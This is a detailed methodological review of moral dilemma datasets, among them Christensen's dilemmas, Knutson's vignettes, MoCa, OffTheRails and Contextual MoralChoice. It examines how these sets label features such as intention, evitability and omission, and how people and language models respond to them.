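Christensen and colleagues gave the dilemmas in Spanish to 43 undergraduates, who answered on a scale from 1 ("No, I don't do it") to 7 ("Yes, I do it"). All four features affected the average answer. Participants were more willing to kill impersonally than personally (4.72 against 4.07), and more willing when the victim would have died anyway (4.63 against 4.15). They were slightly more willing when the killing would also save their own lives (4.51 against 4.28). They were also more willing to kill as a side effect than as a means, but this difference depended heavily on the other features.

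| Dilemmas | Side effect | Means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.55 | 4.24 | 0.31 |
| Personal | 4.33 | 3.81 | 0.51 |
| Impersonal | 4.77 | 4.66 | 0.11 |
| Saves the decision-maker too | 4.42 | 4.60 | −0.18 |
| Saves only others | 4.68 | 3.87 | 0.81 |
| Avoidable death | 4.41 | 3.89 | 0.52 |
| Inevitable death | 4.69 | 4.58 | 0.11 |

Intention mattered for personal killings but had no significant effect for impersonal ones, which is consistent with the interaction Greene and colleagues found. It also had no significant effect when the victim would have died anyway. The effect of intention differed most according to who benefited. When the killing would save only others, participants clearly preferred the death to be a side effect. When it would save them too, they were slightly more willing to kill if the death was a means, but this reversal is not significant after correcting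 for the number of tests.

The average difference of 0.31 therefore describes hardly any of the dilemmas, and a different mix of dilemmas would change it. If about four fifths of the dilemmas put the decision-maker's own life at risk, the averages in the table would imply almost no effect of intention, since 0.2 × 0.81 − 0.8 × 0.18 is about 0.02.

Two more interactions were significant. The chance to save themselves raised participants' willingness by 0.45 points in impersonal dilemmas but made no difference in personal ones. The inevitability of the death raised willingness by 0.60 points in impersonal dilemmas and 0.36 in personal ones. Benefit recipient and evitability were the only pair of factors that did not interact.

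Like the analysis by Greene et al., this one treats only the participants as a sample, so the reported significance does not extend to new dilemmas. The interaction between intention and benefit recipient is 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99 points, based on groups of 8 to 16 dilemmas. If average answers to dilemmas with the same labels have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, differences between dilemmas alone would give the interaction a standard error of about 0.5. The evidence would still be suggestive, but much weaker than the reported p-value of under 0.001 indicates.

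The new set did not reproduce the reaction-time difference from 2001. Participants took about 5.7 seconds on average whether they accepted or refused the killing.

### Ratings of real events

Christensen's labels suit dilemmas about killing in which everything is certain. Knutson and colleagues wanted material from ordinary life. Jessica Escobedo, a co-author, had collected 758 first-person accounts from 100 adults in Southern California, using prompts such as "guilty", "honest" and "worst life event". The group condensed these into 312 vignettes averaging 43 words. Thirty people then each rated all the vignettes on 13 seven-point scales, making 4,056 ratings per person.

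The scales cover harm to others, benefit to the actor, benefit to others, premeditation, illegality, violation of social norms and moral appropriateness. They also cover emotional intensity, emotional aversion, how much the event involves other people ("socialness"), how often such events happen and how familiar they are. In one vignette, the narrator lends money to a friend who is struggling to earn a living as a musician.

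This vignette describes a finished act rather than a choice, so it is not strictly a dilemma. A researcher could turn it into one by adding, for instance, that the narrator needs the money for rent. The researcher would then have to collect new ratings, because readers might see the benefit and the harm differently.

### Three factors in place of ten ratings

Many of the ratings are correlated. Factor analysis uses these correlations to look for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that account for most of the variation. Each rating has a loading on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the loading is the correlation between the rating and the factor, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

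Knutson and colleagues left out the frequency and familiarity scales and reduced the other ten to three factors. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) reprints the loadings.

| Rating | Norm violation | Intention | Social affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral appropriateness | −0.96 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Social norm violation | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
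| Benefit to others | −0.88 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harm to others | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Illegality | 0.74 | 0.12 | −0.29 |
| Premeditation | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Benefit to the actor | 0.24 | 0.77 | −0.34 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.90 |
| Socialness | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Emotional aversion | 0.34 | −0.26 | 0.76 |

The squares of the 30 loadings add up to 7.9, so the three factors retain about 79% of the variation in the ten ratings. With three levels each, the ten ratings would make 59,049 cells to count, while the three factors would make 27. The analysis also shows that some scales are nearly redundant. For these vignettes, ratings of moral appropriateness add little information to ratings of social norm violation.

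But features that tend to go together in everyday life are still distinct. Harm and illegality both load on norm violation, yet their loadings imply a correlation of only about 0.46, so each explains about a fifth of the variation in the other. Mocking a bereaved friend is harmful but legal, and crossing an empty road against a red light may be illegal but harmless. A dilemma set should include such cases because they show which feature affects the answer. A researcher who balanced the set only on norm violation might not notice that these cases were missing.

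The norm violation factor also includes the moral judgment itself. Moral appropriateness has the strongest loading, so using this factor to predict people's moral judgments would largely mean predicting those judgments from themselves. An annotation scheme should separate properties of the situation from readers' judgments of it.

The reduction can also hide the conflict that makes a story a dilemma. Harm to others and benefit to others load on norm violation with opposite signs. Both are high in a dilemma about killing one person to save five, so they may largely cancel out and give the dilemma a norm violation score similar to that of an event that neither harms nor helps anyone.

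The factors have held up fairly well with other raters. Yazdanpanah and colleagues had 25 hospital employees in Tehran rate translations of 150 of the vignettes, except for four that did not suit Iranian culture. They found the same three factors, but the loading of socialness on social affect fell from 0.76 to 0.34. In a shortened set of 40 vignettes, socialness loaded most strongly on intention. The Iranian analysis extracted factors by a different method and let them correlate, so some of the change may be due to the statistics rather than culture. The shift within the Iranian data is harder to dismiss because only the selection of vignettes changed, which shows that the factors depend partly on which vignettes are in the set.

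Other researchers later found similar factors in the ratings of 661 American students, using three shorter sets of 39 vignettes each. They chose the vignettes for each set by a method close to a feature count, taking one rated low, one middling and one high on each of the 13 scales. Ratings more than one standard deviation from the average counted as low or high. This ensures that every level of every scale appears in each set, but it does not control how the levels are combined, so a set could still lack harmful acts that benefit others.

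### MoCa: labels from earlier papers

Nie and colleagues compared the judgments of people and language models on 144 stories about causation and 62 about moral permissibility. The moral stories come from four papers. Four of the five features in the scheme match Christensen's under slightly different names. The fifth, "locus of intervention", is whether the decision-maker acts on the source of the danger or on the potential victims. For example, if a hijacked plane is about to hit a crowded building, shooting it down acts on the source, while diverting it into a building with fewer people acts on the victims.

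According to the appendix, the moral labels came from the original papers, and the two annotators only marked the passages that supported each label. The main text's statement that two experts labelled the features in each story therefore does not mean that they checked the moral labels independently. Their overlap, the amount of text that both marked divided by the amount that either marked, was 0.84, so they found the evidence in similar places. The paper reports no measure of agreement on the labels themselves for any of the five moral features.

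The stories are less varied in origin than the four papers suggest. The table below gives the number of labelled passages for each feature, along with the tendencies that the group describes. The counts for the first four features are exactly what Christensen's 46 dilemmas would give with two stories added, so these features seem to depend almost entirely on that earlier set and its labels.

| Feature | Passages at each level | People's usual tendency | Models |
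|---|---|---|---|
| Means or side effect | 30 and 18 | Accept side effects more | No clear preference for side effects in any model |
| Personal force | 24 and 24 | Accept personal harm less | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people |
| Evitability | 26 and 22 | Accept inevitable harm more | ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 accepted it much more than other models did |
| Who benefits | 26 and 22 | Accept acts that also save the decision-maker more | Claude v1 leaned the same way; ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way |
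| Locus of intervention | 6 and 4 | Prefer to act on the source of danger | No clear tendency |

The printed heading for locus of intervention lists 48 passages, but only a count of ten is consistent with the stated total of 202 and the larger group's 60% share.

Nie and colleagues estimated these tendencies from 25 yes/no answers to each story, collected from people in the United States and Britain. They calculated an AMCE for each feature by subtracting the average answer at one level from the average at the other. The models they tested all date from 2023 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are of historical interest. The method is still useful because it helps identify which features caused a model's disagreements with people, which a measure of overall agreement does not show.

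Confounded features would bias these differences. Nie and colleagues argue that stories from papers on different theories should have a roughly random mix of features, but they concede that their selection of stories may have biased the estimates. Their argument is weak if most of the stories come from a single set. The features in that set were not assigned at random, and at least four of its pairs change two features at once.

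The small number of stories is a bigger problem. If the share of people who answer "yes" has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between stories with the same label, then with 30 stories at one level and 18 at the other, the 95% margin of error for the AMCE is about 15 points. The chat models gave only a "yes", "no" or "not sure" to each story, so their standard deviation could be nearer 50 points, which would give a margin of about 29. Locus of intervention has only six stories at one level and four at the other, so the margins would be 32 points with the smaller standard deviation and 63 with the larger. The finding that no model clearly preferred side effects is therefore weak evidence that the models ignored the distinction. They may have had a preference about as large as people's, but 48 stories were too few to detect it.

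The five labels also miss features with strong effects. In one story, the decision-maker can save hundreds of children during the Second World War by killing five children of a particular race. Participants overwhelmingly refused, but none of the labels records that the victims are children or that they are selected by race. The refusals lower the average for each level the story is labelled with.

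### One dilemma under two schemes

In one of Christensen's dilemmas, a rescue helicopter with a technical fault is too heavy to stay in the air, and everyone on board will die unless the decision-maker throws out an injured patient. The table applies the rules of Christensen and colleagues and the scales of Knutson and colleagues to this dilemma. The ratings are guesses at what readers would give.

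| Aspect | Christensen's categories | Knutson's scales |
|---|---|---|
| How she causes the harm | Personal | No scale |
| Who benefits | Self, along with others | Benefit to the actor high; benefit to others high |
| Whether the patient would die anyway | Inevitable | No scale, though raters may lower their rating of harm |
| Intention | Side effect, on one reading | Premeditation low |
| Severity of the harm | No label, since every dilemma involves a death | Harm to others high |
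| Legality | No label | Raters have to guess |

The schemes differ most on intention. For Christensen and colleagues, whether a death is intended depends on what saves the others. If the patient landed unhurt, the helicopter would still be lighter, so the death looks like a side effect. But in the older set every personal killing was classed as a means, and a labeller could defend this on the grounds that the plan requires getting rid of the patient. A scheme therefore has to specify which test applies in such cases.

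Knutson's intention factor instead combines premeditation with benefit to the actor. In this dilemma, premeditation is low and benefit is high, because the decision-maker acts on the spot and saves her own life, so the dilemma would get a middling score. A gift to a stranger that someone had planned for months might also get a middling score, because premeditation is high and benefit to the actor is low. Two researchers could both report that their sets were balanced on "intention" when they had measured different things.

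A small change to the story creates a disagreement about personal force. Suppose the patient is strapped to a platform that the decision-maker must tip by turning a heavy crank. This is probably personal under Christensen's rule, because she has to carry out the act herself. Nie and colleagues define impersonal harm as indirect involvement and give the use of a device as an example, so a labeller who followed their definition might well choose "impersonal". Such conflicts are hard to notice when the labels come from one source and the definitions from another.

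### Choices that every scheme has to make

Categories suit facts such as the victim's relationship to the decision-maker. They are easier to count than ratings and take much less work to collect. Christensen's scheme requires 184 labels, or 368 if two people label everything, while the 30 raters of Knutson's vignettes supplied more than 120,000 ratings. Scales are better for matters of degree, such as the severity of a loss, and averaging over many raters reduces the influence of any one person. But a rating measures how readers perceive an event, which can differ between countries. A scale also needs cut-off points before anyone can count levels. If "low" means low for the set, as in the shortened versions of Knutson's vignettes, the mildest injury in a collection of atrocities counts as low harm. Fixed descriptions of each level, such as "a job" for serious stakes and "a life" for grave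 ones, allow comparisons between sets.

Some schemes place each story in a single moral category. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) criticise this practice in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, noting that an earlier collection classified helping to build a home for the needy as charitable but neither cooperative nor friendly. They point out that different kinds of moral content often occur together and can change each other's effects. For example, people judge a teacher who hits a student differently from a student who hits a teacher, even if the pain is the same. They therefore had all 2,941 photographs in their own collection rated on every moral dimension.

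Labelling every dilemma on every feature avoids most of this problem, but a single feature may still need more than one label. The pharmacist, for example, is both an employee and a sister. In the helicopter dilemma, the killing saves the decision-maker and the other passengers, so the label "self" leaves out the passengers. A scheme can allow several labels or define a combined level such as "self and others", but it should not leave labellers to pick whichever label seems more important.

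Features can also describe either a single option or the whole dilemma. Christensen and colleagues could label the proposed killing alone because the alternative was always to do nothing. In most everyday dilemmas, including the pharmacist's, each option harms different people in a different way. Labellers should therefore record stakes, number, reversibility, relationship, agency and intention separately for each option. Role obligations and uncertainty about the facts usually need only one label each per dilemma, because they describe the decision-maker's position.

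Another choice is whether labellers may infer facts the text does not state. Christensen and colleagues tested whether readers make such inferences by varying the question at the end of their dilemmas. For about half of the participants, the question repeated how the side effect would kill the victim, while the others had to rely on the story. The answers did not differ significantly, which suggests that readers understood the harm without the reminder, although a small difference could go undetected with groups of 21 and 22. Inference is riskier when a text is short. Having labellers mark the supporting words, as in MoCa, is a practical safeguard, because a labeller who cannot find any is probably guessing.

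Intention can be hard to label even when the labeller is given the relevant passage. Nie and colleagues gave such passages to an early OpenAI model, which chose correctly between means and side effect only 57.9% of the time, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. The model did better on who benefits, at 77.5%. We can't infer much about current models from such an old result, but it fits the helicopter case, where the answer depends on imagining what would happen if the victim survived.

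None of the three schemes has a label for facts that the text leaves out. Christensen and colleagues had little need for one, since they wrote their dilemmas to specify all four features. Knutson's raters had to choose a number from 1 to 7 even if a vignette gave no relevant information, so a 4 may mean that an act was moderately premeditated or that the rater had no idea. In the later study of American students, the slider for each rating started at 4, so a 4 could also mean that a participant had not moved it.

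In MoCa, annotators could assign as many or as few features as they liked, so a missing label might mean that the feature was absent, overlooked or not applicable. The narrator who lends money to a musician harms nobody, so it makes no sense to ask whether the harm is a means. The question does apply to the pharmacist, but the text doesn't answer it. Labellers should record "not applicable" for the loan and "not stated" for the pharmacist, because an extra sentence could settle her intention, while the question would apply to the loan only if the plot changed.

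## OffTheRails: features fixed before a language model writes the story

Christensen and colleagues wrote just 46 stories by hand to fit chosen labels. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write the stories instead. Their set, OffTheRails, contains 400 dilemmas, and they fixed three features of each one before GPT-4 wrote any of the text.

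### From a causal graph to eight stories

The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each feature changes one part of the graph.

| Feature | Levels | Difference in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Causal structure | Means or side effect | The action causes the harm and the harm causes the good outcome, or the action causes both separately |
| Evitability | Evitable or inevitable | The harm depends on the agent, or an outside cause would produce it anyway |
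| Action | Commission or omission | The agent causes the harm, or fails to prevent it |

Three features with two levels each make eight combinations. The researchers wanted 50 scenarios in all eight versions, which gives the 400 dilemmas.

GPT-4 first supplies the parts of a dilemma: an action open to the agent, a harm, a good outcome, and two other causes of that harm, one that the agent could prevent and one that nobody could. It then turns the parts into sentences that follow fixed patterns, such as a statement that the harm would not happen if the agent did not act. Finally, the researchers join the sentences for each combination of features into a complete dilemma.

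In one scenario, an architect called Noor has the chance to renovate a city park. Three of its eight versions run as follows.

| Version | What the story states |
|---|---|
| Means, evitable, commission | Improving the park requires taking it away from residents for a time, which inconveniences and disappoints them. This would not happen if Noor did not renovate. She renovates. |
| Means, inevitable, commission | The same, except that residents would lose the park anyway because the city has ordered construction there. She renovates. |
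| Means, evitable, omission | Noor's colleague has the chance to renovate, and residents would keep the park if Noor prevented it. She does not prevent it. |

The evitable and inevitable versions in which Noor renovates differ by only one sentence, but that sentence changes more than evitability. If residents will lose the park whatever she does, her renovation does them no further harm, and it is hard to see what moral reason she has against it. The story may then no longer be a dilemma. Many people think killing a doomed victim in a trolley case is still wrong, but few would say the same about closing a park that residents would lose anyway.

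The omission version adds a colleague. Noor is no longer chiefly responsible, and it is unclear from the story whether she has any authority over the colleague. A reader who judges her differently may be reacting to the omission, to the colleague's responsibility or to doubts about her right to interfere.

### The gap between intended and realised features

The plan for OffTheRails scores perfectly on the measures of spread described earlier. Each of the eight combinations has 50 dilemmas, so there are eight effective cells out of eight, and no feature predicts another. These scores apply only to the graph, however, and GPT-4 did not always write stories that matched it.

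The main difficulty was that GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish means from side effects when the researchers asked for both structures in a single response. They therefore split the work into two stages. In the first, GPT-4 wrote the means story and the side-effect story in response to separate requests, under human supervision. In the second, it produced the four versions of each story without supervision.

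A poster for the project, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), argues that a model can fill in a template without being good at the resulting test. If so, models could write tests of abilities they lack. This is plausible for evitability, where GPT-4 only has to name another cause of the harm and the template supplies the rest. It is less plausible for causal structure, where GPT-4 has to invent a harm that the good outcome requires, and so has to draw the same distinction that the finished dilemma depends on.

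*Off The Rails* (Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, 2023) estimates the error rate for an earlier version of the set. Two experts from the team checked whether each scenario followed its assigned structure. One accepted 88% and the other 92%, and they agreed on about 92%. These figures imply that seven scenarios failed at least one expert's check but only three failed both, so the experts often disagreed about which scenarios had failed. Their agreement corrected for chance is about 0.55, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

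They also knew which structure to look for. In a stricter check, people would work out the structure from the story alone, without seeing the intended label. The park scenario might fail that check. If a larger park opened next door on the day the work began, residents would miss nothing and Noor's improvements would still succeed. By the usual test, the residents' disappointment is therefore a side effect, although the dilemma is labelled "means". A labeller could reply that the real harm is the closure, which the work does require, so the label depends on how the labeller describes the harm.

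The template for means stories includes the words "As a means to", which encourages the intended answer. Someone who rates Noor harshly may be responding to that phrase rather than to the structure of the events. Blind labellers should see the stories with such phrases removed. The researchers could then publish a table comparing intended and realised labels, and base the feature counts on the realised ones.

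### Severity as a hidden difference

The second problem with the first version was that its features were clearly confounded. Five lab members rated, from 1 to 5, the harm and the good in the ten scenarios the team planned to show participants. Harm averaged 4.10 in the means stories and 2.80 in the side-effect stories. Good was also higher in the means stories, at 4.40 against 3.10.

Nobody asked GPT-4 for this difference. In one means story, a military strategist must order the killing of a child to get approval for a mission that could save countless lives. In one side-effect story, a new kindergarten programme helps the children learn but makes them tired. Perhaps a truly necessary harm is easier to invent when it is dramatic. The killing, for example, is a more convincing means than closing Noor's park.

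A hundred people rated the dilemmas. Each additional point of harm severity lowered their ratings of moral permissibility by about 0.57 points on a five-point scale, while none of the three planned features had a clear effect on permissibility in the main analysis.

A second analysis controlled for the harm and good ratings, but it may not have removed the confounding. The estimated advantage of side effects over means fell from 0.09 points to 0.04. If each point of harm lowers the estimate by 0.57, a 1.3-point gap in harm should have shifted it by about 0.7. Fränken and colleagues describe the control as the average rating for each scenario. If that average covered both the means story and the side-effect story, it could not correct for a difference between them.

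For the 2024 set, Fränken and colleagues controlled severity during the writing. They showed GPT-4 examples of mild and severe harms and asked it to pair a mild harm with a mildly good outcome, and a severe harm with a very good one. Experiment 1 tested whether this had worked. It used ten scenarios, each with a mild and a severe harm, and a mildly good and a very good outcome, under both causal structures, giving 80 descriptions. Eighty participants each rated 40 descriptions on a seven-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

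Participants rated severe harms 1.42 points worse than mild ones (95% credible interval 1.32 to 1.53) and very good outcomes 0.69 points better than mildly good ones (0.59 to 0.81). A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, according to the statistical model. Ratings did not differ credibly between means and side-effect stories, so the new prompt had fixed the fault in the first version.

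The match between harm and good is less certain. Going from mild to severe made the harm worse by twice as much as it made the good outcome better, so the severe stories lean towards harm. Because these contrasts compare mild outcomes with strong ones, they also cannot show whether a mild harm was about as bad as the good outcome paired with it was good.

### Experiment 2

The main experiment used the same ten scenarios, but only with mild harms and mild goods. Each of 100 new participants read 16 dilemmas, two from each combination of features, so each dilemma was rated by 20 people. They rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the agent's action was morally permissible and that the agent intended the negative outcome.

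| Difference in average rating | Permissible | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Commission minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

Fränken and colleagues predicted that all three differences would be negative for permissibility and positive for intention. The results for causal structure and evitability matched both predictions. People found it less permissible to cause a harm that was a means or would not otherwise have happened, and they were more inclined to think the agent intended it.

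OffTheRails reports no credible effect of commission versus omission. This is accurate for intention, but the paper's table gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.15 for permissibility, which excludes zero. The researchers had made an interval that excludes zero their criterion for confirming a prediction. By that criterion, there is an effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted, since participants found causing the harm slightly more permissible than letting it happen. The effect is almost as large as the one for means versus side effects (0.08 against 0.09), which the paper counts as a success.

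Both effects are tiny, about 2% of the scale's range, and rest on only ten scenarios. The analysis included random effects for items and participants, but the paper doesn't mention letting a feature's effect vary between scenarios. If the effect of omission had a standard deviation of 0.3 points between scenarios, that alone would give an average over ten scenarios a standard error of nearly 0.1. Neither 0.08 nor 0.09 would then be distinguishable from zero, though the evitability effect of 0.24 probably would be.

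Wrong labels could have further reduced the measured effect of means. Suppose a fraction a of the stories labeled as means really describe side effects, and a fraction b of those labeled as side effects really describe means. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. With 10% errors of each kind, a true difference of 0.11 would appear as about 0.09.

That correction is too small to explain why the effect is so much weaker here than in the set by Christensen and colleagues. Their average difference was 0.31 on a seven-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's range, compared with 2% in OffTheRails. Labelling errors alone could account for the drop only if a and b added up to more than half. The team's own checks of the first version give no sign of a total that high, although it is conceivable if many of the means stories resemble the park. The lower stakes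 and the change of question are other likely causes, since Christensen and colleagues asked people what they would do.

The researchers gave the same 80 dilemmas to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Both gave lower permissibility ratings when the harm was a means or evitable, and neither clearly distinguished commission from omission. Correlations between their ratings and people's ranged from 0.44 to 0.58. On the intention question, the models often chose the neutral or lowest answer, which leaves little variation to analyse. Newer models have long since replaced both, and GPT-4 had written the dilemmas it was answering.

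### What mild harms leave out

Keeping the harms mild was reasonable because nearly everyone may condemn an extreme act, such as killing a child, whatever its other features. But it also meant that the experiment did not vary the stakes, so the results cannot show whether the difference between means and side effects grows when someone could lose a job or a life.

In the lethal cases of *CORDA*, models more readily followed a prescribed rule when a lever caused the harm than when obeying meant sacrificing a patient for organs. These cases differ in both intention and directness, so they don't isolate causal structure. But they suggest that how a harm comes about affects current models when lives are at stake, and a test with only mild harms may understate this effect.

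The researchers could instead have made severity a fourth feature, with all eight versions of each scenario at both levels. Experiment 1 had already produced severe harms for the ten scenarios. They could then have reported each effect separately for mild and severe harms, but they would have needed twice as many ratings for the same precision at each level. An intermediate level, such as the loss of a job, might also have avoided the problem of universal condemnation. Later sets cross more features.

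The template leaves other features to GPT-4. Noor's story has minor stakes, a reversible loss, many victims, no close relationship and a certain outcome. The other 49 scenarios could share all these labels without breaking the template's rules. The prompt for the first version enforced some variety by setting the first letters of the agent's name and profession and instructing GPT-4 to choose a harm unlike those in the examples. This produces urban planners, strategists and kindergarten teachers, but a new profession doesn't guarantee a new relationship to the victim. Fränken and colleagues call the set diverse, and its topics are. Showing that the scenarios are also diverse in the eight features would require labeling the finished stories.

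### Weak manipulation or no effect?

Fränken and colleagues expected people to judge omissions more leniently because earlier experiments had found this, though the effect is weak in some studies. They offer two explanations for their results. The omission stories involve a second agent, so they may prompt different intuitions from a story in which someone fails to interfere with a runaway trolley. The evitable stories also leave open whether someone else would have caused the harm if the agent had not, which makes the distinction between evitable and inevitable harm less clear.

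The second agent is a persuasive explanation because the colleague appears only in the omission versions. The experiment therefore compared acting alone with failing to stop someone else, so it cannot establish that people are indifferent to the distinction between acting and omitting. The first version of the set also found no effect on permissibility (0.00, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10). A second agent is unlikely to be the reason there, because the template for its evitable stories did not call for one. But those omissions had a different weakness. In the only omission story the paper prints, a teacher introduces the tiring kindergarten programme himself and then does not prevent it, which is hardly an omission.

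However, a weak manipulation would normally shrink an effect towards zero, and in the 2024 data the effect is reversed. This may be because Noor earns some credit for the better park when she renovates it herself, but none when she stands by while a colleague does it. The harm is so mild that this credit might outweigh the usual leniency towards omissions. If so, the reversal should disappear when the harm is severe. The reversal may also be due to chance, because there were so few scenarios.

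The newer *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the second agent constant between the two versions of each of its 218 scenarios. In the paper's example, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In one version the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to give it. In the other the friend will go ahead unless someone intervenes, and the question is whether to stop him. Doing nothing leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so a model whose answers depend only on the outcome should act in one version and not in the other.

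The eight models chose inaction in both versions in 6% to 55% of scenarios. In these scenarios too, inaction means failing to stop another person, so this arrangement does not by itself remove a preference for inaction, at least in language models. Lee and colleagues also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who found in 13 pairs of scenarios that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

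The figures from *OMIT* need caution. Inaction always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. The researchers also selected scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. On average, models chose inaction in both versions of a scenario about 30% of the time in this selection, but 17% of the time in a random sample of all valid scenarios. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the lowest rate, chose to act in both versions (23%) far more often than it chose inaction in both.

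*OMIT* also differs in asking what to do, whereas OffTheRails asks for a rating of something already done. A model could recommend against intervening and still judge acts and omissions alike. The OffTheRails result is therefore most likely due to omission stories that were a poor test, though the effect may really be absent in mild, everyday cases. In a better test, Noor would tell her colleague to renovate the park in one version and fail to stop him in the other, and people would say both what she should do and how they judge what she did.

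### Later views of the method

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 66 relied on fixed test cases, which may have been in newer models' training data, and they cite OffTheRails as part of an encouraging trend towards generating new cases. A causal template is well suited to this because, if a published dilemma becomes too familiar, GPT-4 or a successor can write a replacement from the same graph without changing the planned distribution of the three features.

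They criticize the field mainly because almost all its evaluations point out the morally relevant features in advance, and so don't test whether a model would notice them. This criticism also applies to OffTheRails. Noor's story opens with the statement that she faces a moral dilemma. It then describes the harm, what the harm is for and whether it would have happened anyway.

The stories are easier to label because the text usually states evitability and action explicitly. A test of whether models notice these features would have to bury the same facts in a longer account, such as a week of Noor's correspondence with the city, and people would have to check that the facts could still be found. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) lists OffTheRails among moral reasoning benchmarks, but its experiments use a different set, in which philosophers wrote down the considerations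 that a good analysis of each dilemma should mention.

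## Changing one feature in a fixed dilemma: Contextual MoralChoice and the whistleblower prompts

The OffTheRails stories differed in unplanned ways. For example, the omission versions had an extra colleague, and the first edition's means stories were more severe. A researcher can avoid many such differences by changing one feature of a finished dilemma. Peculiarities of the story then affect both versions and largely cancel out in the comparison.

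Sauter and Schirmer's Contextual MoralChoice adds variants of existing dilemmas, made by changing one feature. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sentence story about someone who witnesses a crime, and varies the crime and who committed it.

### Up to three variants of each dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer began with 680 dilemmas from MoralChoice, a set that Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. Each dilemma offers two actions and tests one of ten moral rules, such as "Do not kill". In 544 of them, the original annotators had agreed that exactly one action broke the rule. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote up to three variants of each of these, leaving out any that made no sense, such as one involving a relative in a story with only one person. After a manual review, 302 dilemmas remained.

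| Version | Hostage dilemma | Number of texts | Average description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A gang has kidnapped a group of people, and only killing its leader will save them | 302 | 36 words |
| Consequentialist | Adds that this could prevent deaths and further crimes by the gang | 269 | 46 words |
| Emotional | Adds the hostages' screams on a recording | 138 | 49 words |
| Relational | The hostages are "your family" | 178 | 38 words |

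The relational variant comes closest to changing a single scenario feature, because it replaces a word or two and adds almost nothing. It changes the decision-maker's relationship to the people who suffer from inaction, whereas Tassy and colleagues changed the relationship to the person sacrificed. Partiality towards relatives therefore favours breaking the rule in the hostage dilemma but keeping it in theirs, which is another reason to label relationship separately for each option.

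The emotional variant changes how vividly the text describes the suffering, and vividness is not one of the eight features. The screams add little information because most readers would assume that hostages are terrified.

The consequentialist variant is harder to classify. Sauter and Schirmer wanted it to state a benefit explicitly without changing the outcomes, but the base version of the hostage dilemma does not mention further crimes. A model that becomes more willing to kill the leader may be responding to the emphasis on consequences or to a larger benefit, and only the second would be a response to stakes or number affected.

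### Measuring the shift

Each model answered each text 60 times, with three phrasings of the question, two orders of the answers and ten repetitions. The share of answers that break the rule estimates the model's probability of breaking it, and the contextual preference shift is

shift = p(variant) − p(base)

Suppose a model kills the gang leader in 12 of 60 answers to the base text and in 21 of 60 when the hostages are "your family". The shift is 35% − 20% = 15 percentage points. The average shift over all dilemmas with a relational variant is the AMCE of closeness for that group.

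When a model gave no valid answer to one phrasing, Sauter and Schirmer entered 50%, so a model that refused everything would have a shift of zero and look indifferent to relationships. This should matter little here, since most models refused or gave invalid answers less than 5% of the time.

They tested 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 usually kept the rule. The variants made nearly all the models more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Most models responded most strongly to the consequentialist variant, but some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to the emotion and relationship variants.

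Models that often broke the rule in the base dilemmas tended to shift by about the same number of points as models that rarely broke it. When Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average for a variant against its average for the base dilemmas, the slopes were 1.07, 0.87 and 0.89, none of them distinguishable from 1.

### Uneven coverage

The features do not cover the same dilemmas because some variants made no sense. Only 108 dilemmas have all three variants. The totals imply that another 67 have two and 127 have one. The table gives the number of variants for six of the ten rules and, in brackets, the average shift across models in percentage points.

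| Rule | Dilemmas available | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | 55 | 45 (10.1) | 34 (4.7) | 49 (4.1) |
| Do not break the law | 55 | 43 (10.5) | 33 (7.3) | 34 (4.5) |
| Do not deprive of pleasure | 45 | 24 (13.4) | 2 (4.3) | 14 (15.7) |
| Do not cause pain | 46 | 10 (6.4) | 2 (6.0) | 5 (4.4) |
| Do not break your promises | 67 | 12 (12.7) | 3 (13.4) | 3 (12.9) |
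| Do not cheat | 56 | 27 (0.4) | 0 | 1 (−1.3) |

The paper's relational counts for all ten rules add up to 188, but it reports a total of 178, so either the total or at least one of the counts is wrong.

Uneven coverage could distort a comparison between features. Dilemmas about cheating make up a tenth of the consequentialist variants but hardly any of the others, and the models' answers barely shifted on them. Weighting the published shifts by the number of variants gives averages of about 9.4 points for consequentialist variants, 6.9 for emotional and 5.7 for relational. If the relational variants had the same mix of rules as the consequentialist ones, their average would be 5.4 points instead of 5.7. The mix of rules therefore does not explain why the models' answers shifted more with outcomes than with relationships.

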